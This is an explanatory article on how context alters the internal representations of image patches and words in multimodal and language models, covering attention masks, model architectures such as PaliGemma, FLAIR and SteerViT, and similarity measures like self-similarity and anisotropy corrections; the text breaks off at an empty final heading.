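# How Context Changes the Internal Representation of the Same Image Patch or Word in Multimodal Models, and How to Measure It

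## What it means for a model to see the same input differently

The duck-rabbit is a line drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. The same outline forms the duck's bill and the rabbit's ears, and viewers generally report one animal at a time. The drawing appeared in a German humour magazine in 1892. The psychologist Joseph Jastrow discussed it in 1899, and Ludwig Wittgenstein later made it famous by using it to illustrate the difference between seeing a picture and seeing it *as* something. Words can be ambiguous in a similar way. "Bat" can mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on the context. Some systems do not settle on one meaning. *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) recounts a finding by Rassin and colleagues that the image generator DALL·E 2, given a prompt containing such a word, often drew both meanings in one picture.

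Multimodal models are neural networks that take in pictures together with text, and both kinds of input can be ambiguous. The internal representation of a patch (a piece of a picture) or a word may depend on its *context*, which is everything else in the model's input. *Contextual modulation* is a change in the internal representation of an unchanged patch or word, caused by a change in its context. Saying that a model "sees" something differently refers to such a change and implies nothing about experience. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about its comparison of human and model reports on the duck-rabbit.

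The term comes from the neuroscience of vision. A neuron in the primary visual cortex responds to stimuli in a small region of the visual field, its classical receptive field. *Potential roles of the interaction between model V1 neurons* reviews recordings from monkeys and cats showing that a stimulus outside that region can strongly alter the neuron's response to a stimulus inside it, mostly by weakening the response. *Distinct mechanisms of contextual modulation for dynamic natural scenes* (Kiniklioglu, Pitcher and Kaiser, 2026) extends this to moving scenes, using brain imaging. Nineteen people watched short clips of a scene inside a small circle, with a ring of scenery around it. The primary visual cortex responded less to the centre when the ring showed the identical scene moving in the same direction. In two regions that specialise in scenes, the overall level of activity did not depend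 on the match between centre and ring, but the fine pattern of activity did. The researchers analysed those two regions whole, without isolating the part that responds to the centre, so the pattern may reflect the ring itself as well as an altered response to the centre. Isolating the response to one part of the input is easier in a neural network, because each patch and word has its own vector that an experimenter can inspect at every layer.

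### From a drawing and a word to vectors

A multimodal model converts its whole input into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Its *vision encoder* is a network that divides an image into a grid of small squares and produces one vector for each. Agate (2026) tested LLaVA-1.6 on the duck-rabbit in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*. That model's encoder takes a picture 336 pixels on a side and cuts it into 14-pixel squares, which makes a 24-by-24 grid of 576 squares. In the duck-rabbit, one square might hold the tip of the bill and another the eye, while many hold blank paper. A small learned component then translates the vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. A vector that represents one square of the image in this way is a *patch token*.

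The language model processes the patch tokens and text tokens together as a single sequence. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) describe this arrangement for two widely used open models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. Image tokens usually make up most of the sequence. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 2,305 image tokens per prompt for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with about 65 for the standing instructions and the question together.

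For text, the model simply looks up each token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a table of fixed starting vectors. A long word may be split into several tokens. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), which used a language model's vectors to interpret brain recordings, gives the example of "corkscrew", which Llama-3.1 splits into "c", "orks" and "crew". To represent such a word, researchers take the vector of the last piece or average the vectors of all the pieces. Because the starting vector depends only on the token, "bat" enters the model as the same list of numbers in "a furry bat" and "a wooden bat", and any difference between the two must arise in later layers.

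### How a layer changes a hidden state

These language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. The four main models in *The Elephant in the Question*, by Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), have between 28 and 42 layers. After each layer, every position in the sequence holds an updated vector, its *hidden state*, which has 3,584 or 4,096 numbers in those models. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) writes the hidden state as h_ℓ(w, c), the vector for word w in context c after layer ℓ. To test for contextual modulation, we hold w and ℓ fixed, vary c, and see whether h changes.

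Within a layer, one position can affect another only through *attention*. From the hidden state at each position, the layer computes three further vectors, known as the query, the key and the value. To update "bat", it takes the query at "bat" and multiplies it, number by number, with the key at each position that "bat" may draw on, then adds up the products to get a score for that position. (In most language models a rule known as the causal mask limits these positions to the token itself and earlier ones.) A further step turns the scores into positive weights a₁, a₂, … that sum to one. The layer then adds the correspondingly weighted values to the hidden state:

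h′ = h + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Real models run many such operations in parallel and combine the results. A second component of the layer then processes each position separately and adds its output too.

In "a furry bat", the position of "bat" may attend strongly to "furry", whose value vector then shifts the hidden state at "bat" in a direction associated with animals. In "a wooden bat", the value vector from "wooden" shifts it differently, even though the network's learned weights are the same. The next layer starts from the shifted vector, so a small early difference can grow with depth. The same computation applies to the patch containing the duck's bill, which can draw on other patches and on any text the causal mask lets it attend to.

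To find out whether context has changed the representation of the bill, an experimenter runs the model twice with the same pixels in that patch and different surroundings, and records the patch's hidden state at the same layer each time. Using the same layer matters because layers differ in the typical size and spread of their numbers. Braun and colleagues had to re-centre and rescale a vector before they could carry it from one layer to another. The usual measure of agreement between the two vectors is their cosine similarity:

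cos(h₁, h₂) = (h₁ · h₂) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. It ignores their lengths.

### Moved, changed in content, changed in effect

In such a comparison, it is easy to confuse three claims that each need their own evidence: that the vector moved, that the information in it changed, and that the model's answer changed.

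Movement is the easiest to establish, since any cosine below 1 is enough, but it is also the least informative. Abhinandan and colleagues measured how a chat program's standing instructions affect the patches of ordinary photographs in Qwen3-VL. Two sentences about a curious user and a polite assistant, which have no bearing on what any picture shows, lowered the average cosine to 0.91 relative to the same patches when the image stood alone. If such instructions came before the duck-rabbit and shifted its patches by a similar amount, that would be no reason to think the model had switched to interpreting the drawing as a rabbit.

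A vector that changed because of those two sentences does carry new information, namely a trace of the sentences. A claim about information therefore has to name a property. For the duck-rabbit, the claim is that a patch's vector now carries more evidence of a rabbit, or less of a duck, and a researcher needs a way to measure that property in the vector to support it.

Braun and colleagues tested this for words with two meanings, using three models that can generate images as well as process text. Each test sentence used an ambiguous word twice, once in each meaning, as with a whiskered seal and a red wax seal. They took the word's hidden state at each place and inserted it into an image request such as "a photo of a thing", replacing the vector for "thing". Out of 80 sentences, the models generated correct images of both meanings for 42, 44 and 59. When the request contained the bare word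 instead of the hidden state, the count was zero for all three models. This is good evidence of a change in content, because the word was the same at both places and only the hidden state could indicate which meaning to generate.

The distance between two vectors is a poor guide to how much the difference between them matters. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed ambiguous words through three language models in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. The two vectors for a word moved apart in the middle layers and then partly converged in the late ones, where the models' next-word predictions differed most. A small remaining difference can evidently have a large effect if later computation is sensitive to it.

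The content of a patch vector can change without changing the model's answer. Agate strengthened the rabbit-related components in the patch vectors of twelve duck-rabbit images, which LLaVA-1.6 normally captions as ducks, but even at the strongest setting only a third of the captions named a rabbit. Agate edited the vectors directly, without changing the context, so the result does not show what a change of context would do.

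The answer can also change when the representations of the patches do not. In LLaVA the picture comes before the question, and the causal mask prevents its patches from taking in anything that follows. When Takatsuki and colleagues added the hint "It starts with 'r'" to their question about the duck-rabbit, the probability of "rabbit" rose substantially, although the hint could not have altered the patch representations. The hint affected the *read-out*, the step in which the position that produces the answer collects information from earlier positions. A person who says "rabbit" after a hint may well have begun to see a rabbit, but the model's representation of the drawing stays the same, and only the way later text positions use it changes.

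Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether context has changed the hidden state of a word or an image patch. *Is It JUST Semantics?* (2025) had several language models compare uses of "bat" in pairs, and their judgements clearly separated the mammal from the sports bat. This does not show that the distinction is in the hidden state of "bat", since a later position could have computed it by combining "bat" with its neighbours.

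### The kinds of context

The most immediate context for a patch of the duck-rabbit is the rest of the picture. One could change it by surrounding the drawing with reeds or carrots, or by erasing everything but the head. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) did something similar with photographs in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*. They showed each model an object in its full scene and then alone on a grey background, and compared the hidden states patch by patch. They kept only patches that lay wholly inside the object's outline, so that no background pixels could enter the comparison directly. A precaution like this is necessary whenever the picture itself changes, because a patch that straddles the outline is a different input in each version.

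Text before the image is a second source of context. It can be a caption, a story, an earlier question, or a system's standing instructions, which users rarely think about. In a model whose image patches can use information from preceding text, a remark that it is Easter could in principle change the representation of the duck-rabbit before the model produces any answer.

If the same remark comes after the image in a model with a causal mask over its patches, it can affect only the later text positions and the answer. Abhinandan and colleagues checked this with a photograph of a living room in which a television shows football and a cat lies asleep. They asked either what sport was on or what the cat was doing. With the question after the image, the patch representations had a cosine similarity of exactly 1.000 across the two questions at every layer. This makes experiments with text after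 the image useful, because any change in the answer must come from the read-out.

The stated task needs separate treatment because it can come before or after the image, and because it does more than name objects. "Is there a duck?" and "a drawing of a duck" both contain "duck", but only the question makes some parts of the picture relevant to an answer. Song and colleagues tested for this difference on images of coloured shapes. They trained a simple classifier to judge, from the hidden states of an object's patches, whether the question concerned that object. The classifier succeeded in the middle and late layers when the question preceded the image. It stayed at chance when the preceding text was empty, described the objects in the image without asking anything, or described absent objects.

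The same kinds of context apply to the word "bat", with slight changes. The neighbouring words play the role that the rest of the picture plays for a patch, and an earlier image of a cave or a cricket pitch in the prompt also becomes context for the word. In practice, these kinds of context are hard to vary one at a time. For example, moving a question from after the image to before it changes the text that the patches can draw on, but also puts the whole image between the question and the answer.

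## How context can reach an image patch or a word

We can usually tell from a model's architecture, without running an experiment, whether a question can alter the representation of the patch that shows the duck's bill. A change in the context can alter that representation only if a path of attention leads from the changed part of the input to the patch. We can find these paths by following the patch from the pixels to the last layer.

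### Inside the vision encoder

A vision encoder is usually a transformer too. In the standard arrangement, every patch attends to every other patch (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025, *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*). By the last layer, the vector for the bill can carry information from the eye, the back of the head and the blank paper. Drawing reeds around the animal can therefore change the vector for the bill, even if the bill's pixels stay the same. A caption or question cannot change that vector, because the encoder receives only pixels.

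Some systems restrict even the exchange between patches. A common way to handle large pictures is to cut them into pieces and encode each piece separately. In *PaliGemma*, Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) tried this by cutting 448-pixel images into four. Patches from different pieces could then exchange information only in the language model. If a cut ran between the bill and the eye, the encoder could not relate the two. PaliGemma also encodes each picture in a prompt separately, so the encoder cannot relate patches from different pictures.

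A few models have no separate encoder. One is the "unified" 12-billion-parameter model in Google's Gemma 4 family, whose other sizes all have one, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found that this model's early and middle layers act as an implicit image encoder, and that the model's output depends strongly on the vectors at the image positions up to layer 22. In a design like this, text placed before the picture could reach a patch while the network is still encoding it.

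### Why a later question leaves every patch unchanged

The language model applies the causal mask to patches and text alike. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, write the attention step as

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V, where M_ij = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ otherwise.

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all positions, d is the length of a key, and M is the mask. The softmax exponentiates each score, and the exponential of −∞ is zero, so position i gives every later position a weight of exactly zero.

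Suppose the duck-rabbit image comes before the question. We run the model twice, once with "Which way is the duck facing?" and once with "How long are the rabbit's ears?", and look at the patch at position i.

1. Before the first layer, each position up to i holds the same vector in both runs, because the pixels and any text before them are the same.
2. Suppose this is still true after some layer. In the next layer, the update at position i uses only the query at i and the keys and values at positions 1 to i, all of which are equal in the two runs. The layer's other component works on each position separately, so it cannot introduce a difference. Position i therefore ends the layer with the same vector in both runs, and so does every position before it.
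3. By repetition, the patch has the same hidden state in both runs at every layer.

This follows from the mask alone, so it holds for any two questions, however the model was trained. It explains why the patches were the same under both of the living-room questions used by Abhinandan and colleagues. The researchers also converted each patch's hidden state into probabilities over vocabulary words, and these were bit-for-bit identical for the two questions.

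Measurements may still differ slightly between the two runs, because computers round the results of additions and a longer prompt can change the order of the additions, which affects the rounding. A difference larger than rounding error suggests a mistake in the setup. For example, the software may have put the question before the picture or resized the picture differently in the two runs.

The one legitimate exception occurs in systems that delete some of the patches midway through the network to save computation. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of choosing which patches to delete. Its version of FastV keeps the patches that receive the most attention, including attention from the question, so a later question can affect which patches are kept. The remaining patches then have different neighbours to draw on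 in later layers, and their hidden states can differ between two questions even though no patch attended to either question. The paper's own method does not have this side effect in Gemma 3, because it bases its choice on hidden states that the question has not affected.

Engineers rely on the same property of the mask. Liu and colleagues note that a model can compute an image's keys and values once and store them for all later text. When a user asks five questions in a row about one picture, every answer draws on the same stored vectors. Discussion that follows the duck-rabbit cannot change how the model represents that copy of the drawing. If the user sends the picture again, the patches of the second copy can draw on the whole discussion and on every patch of the first copy.

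### What can still get through

In "image-first" prompts, some text usually still comes before the image. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the typical order as system prompt, image, then question. The system prompt therefore reaches the patches, as does any conversation before the image. When Abhinandan and colleagues moved their standing instructions after the image, the shift those instructions had caused disappeared, and the patches exactly matched those of the image alone. Attributing an effect to the question therefore requires keeping all the text before the image the same, including the system prompt.

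Distance can also limit which context reaches a patch or word, because many recent models use sliding-window layers, in which a position attends only to a limited number of nearby tokens. Gemma 3, for example, has five such layers for every full-attention layer. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined Gemma 4 with large images of about 1,080 tokens. In the sliding-window layers, the question tokens were too far from the text before the image to attend to it. The last patches of such an image are almost as far from that text, so information from the text presumably reaches them mainly through the full-attention layers, or indirectly through the patches in between.

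The mask applies to words in the same way. A word after the image can attend to all the image's patches, so "bat" in the question "What is the bat doing?" may have a different hidden state after a photograph of a cave than after one of a cricket pitch. If the question comes before the photograph, "bat" has the same hidden state with either photograph.

The same rule applies to neighbouring words. Under a causal mask, only earlier words can affect a word's hidden state. In "The bat flew away" and "The bat broke in two", the words that settle the meaning come after "bat", so "bat" has the same hidden state in both sentences at every layer, and the difference can appear only at later positions. In "a furry bat", the adjective comes first and can change the hidden state of "bat". An experiment on ambiguous words in a causal model therefore has to put the clue before the word or repeat the word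 after the clue.

### Masks that let patches look ahead

A causal mask makes sense for text, which a model generates from left to right, but a picture has no natural order. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026), a study of how multimodal models separate a picture into regions, describes how patches enter the language model row by row, so the top-left patch can attend to no other patch there, while the bottom-right patch can attend to all of them. The lack of context under the causal mask harmed the early patches most. The study relaxed the mask so that image patches can attend to each other in both directions, while all other attention stays causal.

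Gemma 3 uses a mask of this kind. According to a comment in the code of vLLM, a program for running language models, attention runs both ways between tokens of the same image and is causal otherwise. A patch can therefore draw on the whole image but not, as Gu and colleagues state, on a question that follows it, so its representation stays the same whatever the question is, as in a fully causal model. Also according to the comment, the standard attention routines could not handle this pattern, so the programmers had to write a slower substitute. The mask is worth checking in the software that runs the model as well as in the model's description.

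PaliGemma's input consists of the image, then the prompt, then the answer. The causal mask applies only to the answer, so the image and prompt tokens can all attend to one another. Beyer and colleagues explain that this lets the image tokens "lookahead" at the task and update their representation. The derivation above therefore fails at its second step, because a patch's update uses keys and values from the question. Two questions about the duck-rabbit can produce two sets of patch vectors, even though the picture comes first. When Beyer and colleagues extended the causal mask to the prompt, and then to the image as well, the models performed clearly worse on average across their tasks. This is evidence that letting the image and prompt tokens attend to one another is useful, though they did not measure how much the patch vectors changed.

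Whether image patches can draw on the text depends on the input format as well as the model. *VLM4VLA* (2026), which used PaliGemma to control robots, put instructions such as "pick up cube" in the causally masked part of the sequence, where PaliGemma's answer normally goes, so the patches could not draw on the instruction.

Full two-way attention is also common in models that turn an image and its text into vectors for search, such as *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) and *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026). T5Gemma 2, which Gu and colleagues studied alongside Gemma 3, encodes the image and text together with two-way attention, then generates the answer with a separate decoder.

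Pei and colleagues loosened the causal mask of an already trained LLaVA model so that its image patches could attend to later text. Its score rose from 32.0 to 38.5 on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, and from 22.5 to 23.0 on a similar test with book covers. *Seeing is Understanding* (2025) instead trained models with a mask that lets patches attend to later text. In one example, a photograph of a meal, the patches showing a hamburger and a glass of water attended mostly to the word "where" in the question. These attention weights show that the patches used the access to later text, but one picture is little evidence of what information they took from it.

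### Designs that leave the patches fixed

In another family of models, text affects what the model takes from the image without changing the patch representations. Flamingo (2022) adds cross-attention layers to the language model, in which the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image features. In *Steerable Visual Representations*, Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), whose own model does the reverse, point out that the influence in Flamingo runs from image to text. Moving the question within Flamingo's prompt therefore doesn't change the patch representations.

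FLAIR, a model for matching pictures with captions, applies the same idea in a single step. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *FLAIR*, use the caption to decide how to combine the patches into one vector for the whole image:

v = softmax(t W_q (P W_k)ᵀ / √d) P W_v

Here t is the vector of the caption, P holds the patch vectors, and the three W matrices are learned. A caption about the background gives more weight to the background patches, and a caption about the coffee cup in front gives more weight to the cup's patches. The caption changes the combined vector v but not P. If we gave FLAIR the duck-rabbit with the captions "a duck" and "a rabbit", any difference between the two image vectors would come from how it weighted the same patches.

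Xiao and colleagues also had to prevent a shortcut in training. Suppose the model uses the caption of picture 2 to weight and combine the parts of picture 1, and must then tell the result apart from the caption of picture 1. It could succeed by comparing the two captions and ignoring the picture. They avoided this by comparing the result with the caption of picture 2 instead, so that only the picture could reveal the mismatch. More generally, a representation that depends on a text may resemble that text simply because it contains a trace of it.

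InstructBLIP places a small network called a Q-Former, introduced in its predecessor BLIP-2, between the image encoder and the language model. In the Q-Former, a fixed set of learned query tokens, for example 32 of them, collect information from the patches by cross-attention, and only these tokens go on to the language model (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). In BLIP-2, the query tokens collect the same information whatever the task. InstructBLIP also feeds the instruction into the Q-Former, where it interacts with the query tokens and influences what they collect (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023).

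Without the instruction in the Q-Former, one version's average score on the datasets used in training fell from 94.1 to 89.8, and its score on a test of science questions with pictures fell from 70.4 to 63.4. But the encoder stayed frozen, and its patch vectors did not depend on the instruction. The query tokens do change with the task, but each one can draw on the entire picture and does not stand for any particular patch, so comparing them under two instructions cannot show that the duck's bill in particular has a new representation.

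The table below sets out which contexts can change a patch vector in each design.

| Design | Rest of the picture | Text before the image | Text after the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask over all tokens (LLaVA, Qwen3-VL) | Yes: all patches in the encoder, only earlier ones in the language model | Yes | No |
| Two-way attention within each image (Gemma 3) | Yes, in both networks | Yes | No |
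| Full attention over image and prompt (PaliGemma) | Yes, in both networks | Does not arise, as the image always comes first | Yes, if it is part of the prompt |
| Cross-attention from text to image features (Flamingo) | Yes, in the encoder | No | No |
| Pooling guided by a caption (FLAIR) | Yes, in the encoder | No, only the pooled vector changes | No, only the pooled vector changes |
| Instruction-aware query tokens (InstructBLIP) | Yes, in the encoder | No, only the query tokens change | No, only the query tokens change |

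### SteerViT: text inside the vision encoder

In all of these designs, the vision encoder works without text. Ruthardt and colleagues built SteerViT, a model in which text enters the encoder itself. They started from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and kept its weights frozen. A second frozen network converts a prompt such as "the remote control" into text vectors. They added a small adapter and a cross-attention layer in every other block of the encoder, about 21 million trainable parameters in total. In these layers, the queries come from the patches and the keys and values from the text, so information flows from text to image, the opposite direction from Flamingo.

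The output of each new layer passes through a gate before it is added to the patches:

Z′ = Z + tanh(α) · C

Z holds the patch vectors, C is the output of the cross-attention, and α is a single learned number for that layer. Ruthardt and colleagues set α to zero at the start of training. Since tanh(0) = 0, the text has no effect at first, and the network is identical to DINOv2. But the slope of tanh at zero is 1, so training can still change α and gradually increase the text's effect.

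The model was trained on a task it cannot solve without the prompt. It receives a picture and a description of one object, and a linear classifier predicts from each patch vector whether the object covers that patch. The patch vectors therefore have to contain information about the prompt. The training set had 162,000 images and 2.28 million image-text pairs.

Their main test, CORE, measures whether a prompt can direct the representation of a whole image towards a small object. They took 100 photographs of each of six kinds of scene, such as kitchens and parks, and used an image editor to make five copies of each photograph, each with a different object added. The same kitchen might appear with a bowl of apples in one copy and a bottle of olive oil in another. Given a picture of a kitchen with apples, the model has to find another kitchen with apples among 495 edited pictures of different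 kitchens. A random choice succeeds 20% of the time. The model encodes every picture, including the candidates, with the same prompt describing the apples, so a trace of the prompt alone would be the same in all of them and could not help to pick out the right one.

DINOv2, which takes no prompt, tends to match kitchens that look alike overall, so it chose correctly in only 43.7% of cases. SteerViT reached 96.0%, and FLAIR 81.3%. When Ruthardt and colleagues gave SteerViT a prompt for the wrong object, its accuracy fell by 48.3 points, to roughly the level of DINOv2. A wrong prompt did not affect CLIP, an older model that encodes images and text separately. Ruthardt and colleagues had added CLIP's text vector to its image vector, which hardly changes which images resemble each other.

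InternVL3-1B, a small multimodal language model, lost only 7.6 points with a wrong prompt, but it had scored just 47% with the right one. The other three multimodal language models in the test lost between 15 and 24 points. These figures don't directly measure changes in patch representations because, for these models, Ruthardt and colleagues took the hidden state of the last token, after an instruction to summarise the image in one word. The prompt may have affected only that read-out.

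A variant of SteerViT that adds the text only after DINOv2's last layer still scored 93.3% on CORE, so a high score does not require text inside the encoder either. Adding the text earlier helped more on a harder task, recognising a particular mug or shoe from a detailed description, where the score was 58.1 with text inside the encoder and 36.6 with text added afterwards. It also helped more with other encoders, raising the CORE score from 75.4% to 91.3% for SigLIP and from 41.0% to 74.9% for MAE. DINOv2 probably scores well even with late text because its final features already contain most of what is needed to find an added object. SteerViT's vectors stay close to those of plain DINOv2 until the last few blocks and then move away sharply, which is consistent with this explanation.

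### The price of steering

A model could become perfectly steerable by replacing the patch vectors with the text, but the vectors would then be useless for anything else. Ruthardt and colleagues therefore also measured how much visual information remains. On three fine-grained classification tasks, a linear classifier's average accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 87.7%, but the change varied by task. With the prompts "the dog", "the bird" and "the car", accuracy rose from 89.1% to 94.3% on dog breeds but fell from 94.7% to 91.2% on birds and from 83.8% to 77.7% on car models. The score for finding an object's patches rose slightly, from 53.7 to 55.4. SAM3, a model built to locate objects from a description, was nearly as steerable as SteerViT on CORE, but its features did poorly on general visual tasks.

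The gate makes the balance adjustable after training. Multiplying every α by a factor between 0 and 1 moves the model smoothly from plain DINOv2 to full steering. At a factor of 0.6, the quality scores were slightly higher than DINOv2's, and the model was still highly steerable.

These quality tests favor SteerViT in one respect, because the prompt always names the thing to classify or find. They do not show how well the vectors preserve details that the prompt leaves out. In the test with particular mugs and shoes, SteerViT scored 27.9 when given only a general prompt such as "mug", slightly below DINOv2's 29.6 with no prompt. This suggests that a broad prompt can weaken the details that distinguish one mug from another.

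## Measuring how far a word's representation moves between contexts

Even when a model's architecture lets context affect a word's vector, the size of the effect has to be measured. The standard measures come from Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), which compared the language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. ELMo is a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions. BERT is a transformer in which every word can attend to every other, and GPT-2 is a transformer with a causal mask. Ethayarajh ran sentences from a series of sentence-similarity competitions through each model and studied the words that appeared in at least five different contexts. "Dog", for example, occurs in "A panda dog is running on the road" and in "A dog is trying to get bacon off his back".

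### Three measures

Suppose a word w occurs in n contexts, and its hidden states after layer ℓ are h₁, …, hₙ. Its *self-similarity* is the average cosine over all pairs of these vectors:

SelfSim_ℓ(w) = 1/(n² − n) · Σ_j Σ_{k≠j} cos(h_j, h_k)

A self-similarity of 1 means the vectors all point the same way, so context has not changed their direction. Lower values mean more movement. If three uses of "bat" have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the self-similarity is 0.7. This average doesn't show that two of the uses are close together and the third is far from both, as we would expect if two referred to the animal and one to the sports equipment.

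*Intra-sentence similarity* compares the words of one sentence with one another. For a sentence s of n words, with hidden states h₁, …, hₙ and mean vector m, it is

IntraSim_ℓ(s) = 1/n · Σ_i cos(m, h_i)

Self-similarity and intra-sentence similarity together distinguish two ways context can change a word's representation. If self-similarity is low and intra-sentence similarity is high, the representations of the words in a sentence move towards a common point, as though the same general topic had been added to each. If both are low, the sentence moves each word's representation in a different direction.

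*Maximum explainable variance* concerns how well one fixed vector could stand in for all of a word's hidden states. Older systems such as Word2Vec and GloVe give every word a single "static" vector of this kind. We stack h₁, …, hₙ as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, whose squares give the amount of variation along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The measure is the share that belongs to the largest:

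MEV_ℓ(w) = σ₁² / Σ_i σ_i²

If the value is 1, all the vectors lie along one line, and replacing them with a static vector would lose almost nothing. No single direction accounts for much of the variation when the value is near 0.

### Why a self-similarity of 0.95 can mean opposite things

These numbers are hard to interpret without the same measurements for unrelated words. The vectors inside a language model usually lie in a narrow cone, a property called *anisotropy*, so even the vectors of unrelated words point in similar directions.

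The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98, and almost all of it comes from the first coordinate. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. If every word in the vocabulary has a first coordinate of about 10, that coordinate contains no information specific to the two words these vectors represent, and the second cosine better describes how they relate.

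Now take a word with a self-similarity of 0.95. If random pairs of words average 0.10, the word has hardly moved between contexts. If random pairs average 0.99, its uses differ from one another more than unrelated words do, so context has changed it a great deal. Ethayarajh therefore estimated a baseline for each layer from 1,000 randomly chosen word occurrences and subtracted it:

SelfSim*_ℓ(w) = SelfSim_ℓ(w) − Baseline_ℓ, where Baseline_ℓ is the average of cos(h(x), h(y)) over random occurrences x and y.

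In the two cases above, the adjusted values are 0.85 and −0.04. Ethayarajh adjusted the other two measures in the same way, subtracting each one's own baseline.

The adjustment works poorly when the crowding is extreme. Self-similarity cannot exceed 1, so if the baseline is 0.99, the adjusted value cannot exceed 0.01. An adjusted value near zero could then occur whether context changes the word's representation completely or not at all.

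### What the three models showed

In GPT-2, random pairs of words had an average cosine of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, rising to almost 1 in the last layer. The average also rose in the upper layers of BERT and ELMo, with some exceptions. After this baseline was subtracted, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models, which Ethayarajh took to mean that upper layers produce more context-specific vectors. GPT-2's last layer appeared almost maximally context-specific, but its adjusted self-similarity would be near zero in any case, because the baseline was almost 1 and cosine cannot exceed 1. The decline through GPT-2's middle layers is better evidence, because the baseline hardly changed there.

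In ELMo, the representations of words in the same sentence became more similar in the upper layers. In BERT, they became less similar but stayed more similar than those of random words. In GPT-2, they were no more similar than those of random words in most layers.

Ethayarajh also reported that a static vector could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors in every layer of every model. This figure is hard to reconcile with the formula. For vectors of equal length, the share explained by the largest direction cannot be smaller than the self-similarity. In GPT-2's middle layers, even random words had an average similarity of 0.6, yet the reported share before adjustment was only about 30%. The calculation probably subtracted each word's mean vector first. If so, the result shows that a word's vectors scatter around their mean in many directions, but not that the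 mean would be a poor substitute for them.

The words whose vectors varied most were function words such as "the", "of", "to" and "and". These words have few or no distinct senses, but they appear in many different sentences. Low self-similarity therefore reflects the variety of a word's surroundings at least as much as any change in its meaning. If "bat" moved as far between two sentences as "the" usually does, that distance would not show that the model had switched from the animal sense to the sports equipment.

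Distance can still track differences in a word's sense when the comparison isolates them. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) compared uses of ambiguous words in pairs of sentences and collected human ratings of how similar the two senses were. Cosine similarities from a large version of BERT correlated at 0.69 with the ratings. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, using a smaller BERT, had found a correlation of only 0.21.

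### A few dimensions can decide the cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the crowding to its source. A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, so we can calculate how much dimension i contributes to the similarity of u and v:

CC_i(u, v) = u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, in four models whose vectors have 768 dimensions. In the last layer of GPT-2, three dimensions accounted for 97% of the average cosine. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for at least 99%. These "rogue dimensions" act like the first coordinate in (10, 1) and (10, −1).

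Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether rogue dimensions change which pairs of words look similar or only raise every cosine by a similar amount, as a constant dimension would. They removed the largest dimensions and compared the new cosines with the old ones. After they removed one dimension from BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. After they removed three from GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained 23%. In both layers, a few dimensions had largely determined which words seemed close to each other.

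Some of these dimensions have little effect on the model's predictions. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predictions, though the mismatch between their influence on similarity and on predictions was smaller in BERT. These dimensions also respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input, so two uses of "bat" might look far apart only because one is the first word of the input.

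Timkey and van Schijndel compared four corrections, using human ratings of word similarity as the yardstick. The simplest is to subtract the mean vector, as in the worked example. This helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary greatly from word to word and so still dominate after centring. A method known as all-but-the-top subtracts the mean and also deletes the few directions with the most variation. It worked in general, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. A third option is to replace the numbers in each vector with their ranks, so that a value of 180 counts for no more than being the largest. The most consistent results came from standardisation, which subtracts the mean of each dimension and divides by its standard deviation:

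z = (x − μ)/σ

After standardisation, late layers agreed with the human ratings about as well as middle layers did. Much of the late-layer deterioration in word meaning reported by earlier studies now looks like an artefact of cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated Ethayarajh's analyses with and without the rogue dimensions and found the results extremely sensitive to those dimensions.

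The problem persists in newer models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) tested nineteen text encoders. On encoders with crowded embeddings, measures based on ranks or on summed absolute differences beat the cosine, and removing the dominant dimensions showed that they caused the gap. However, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reviews evidence that attention itself tends to produce crowding, and that crowding may reflect a useful compression of the data. Removing the shared directions could then discard something the model needs, which is a reason to report results both with and without a correction.

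### Choosing a baseline today

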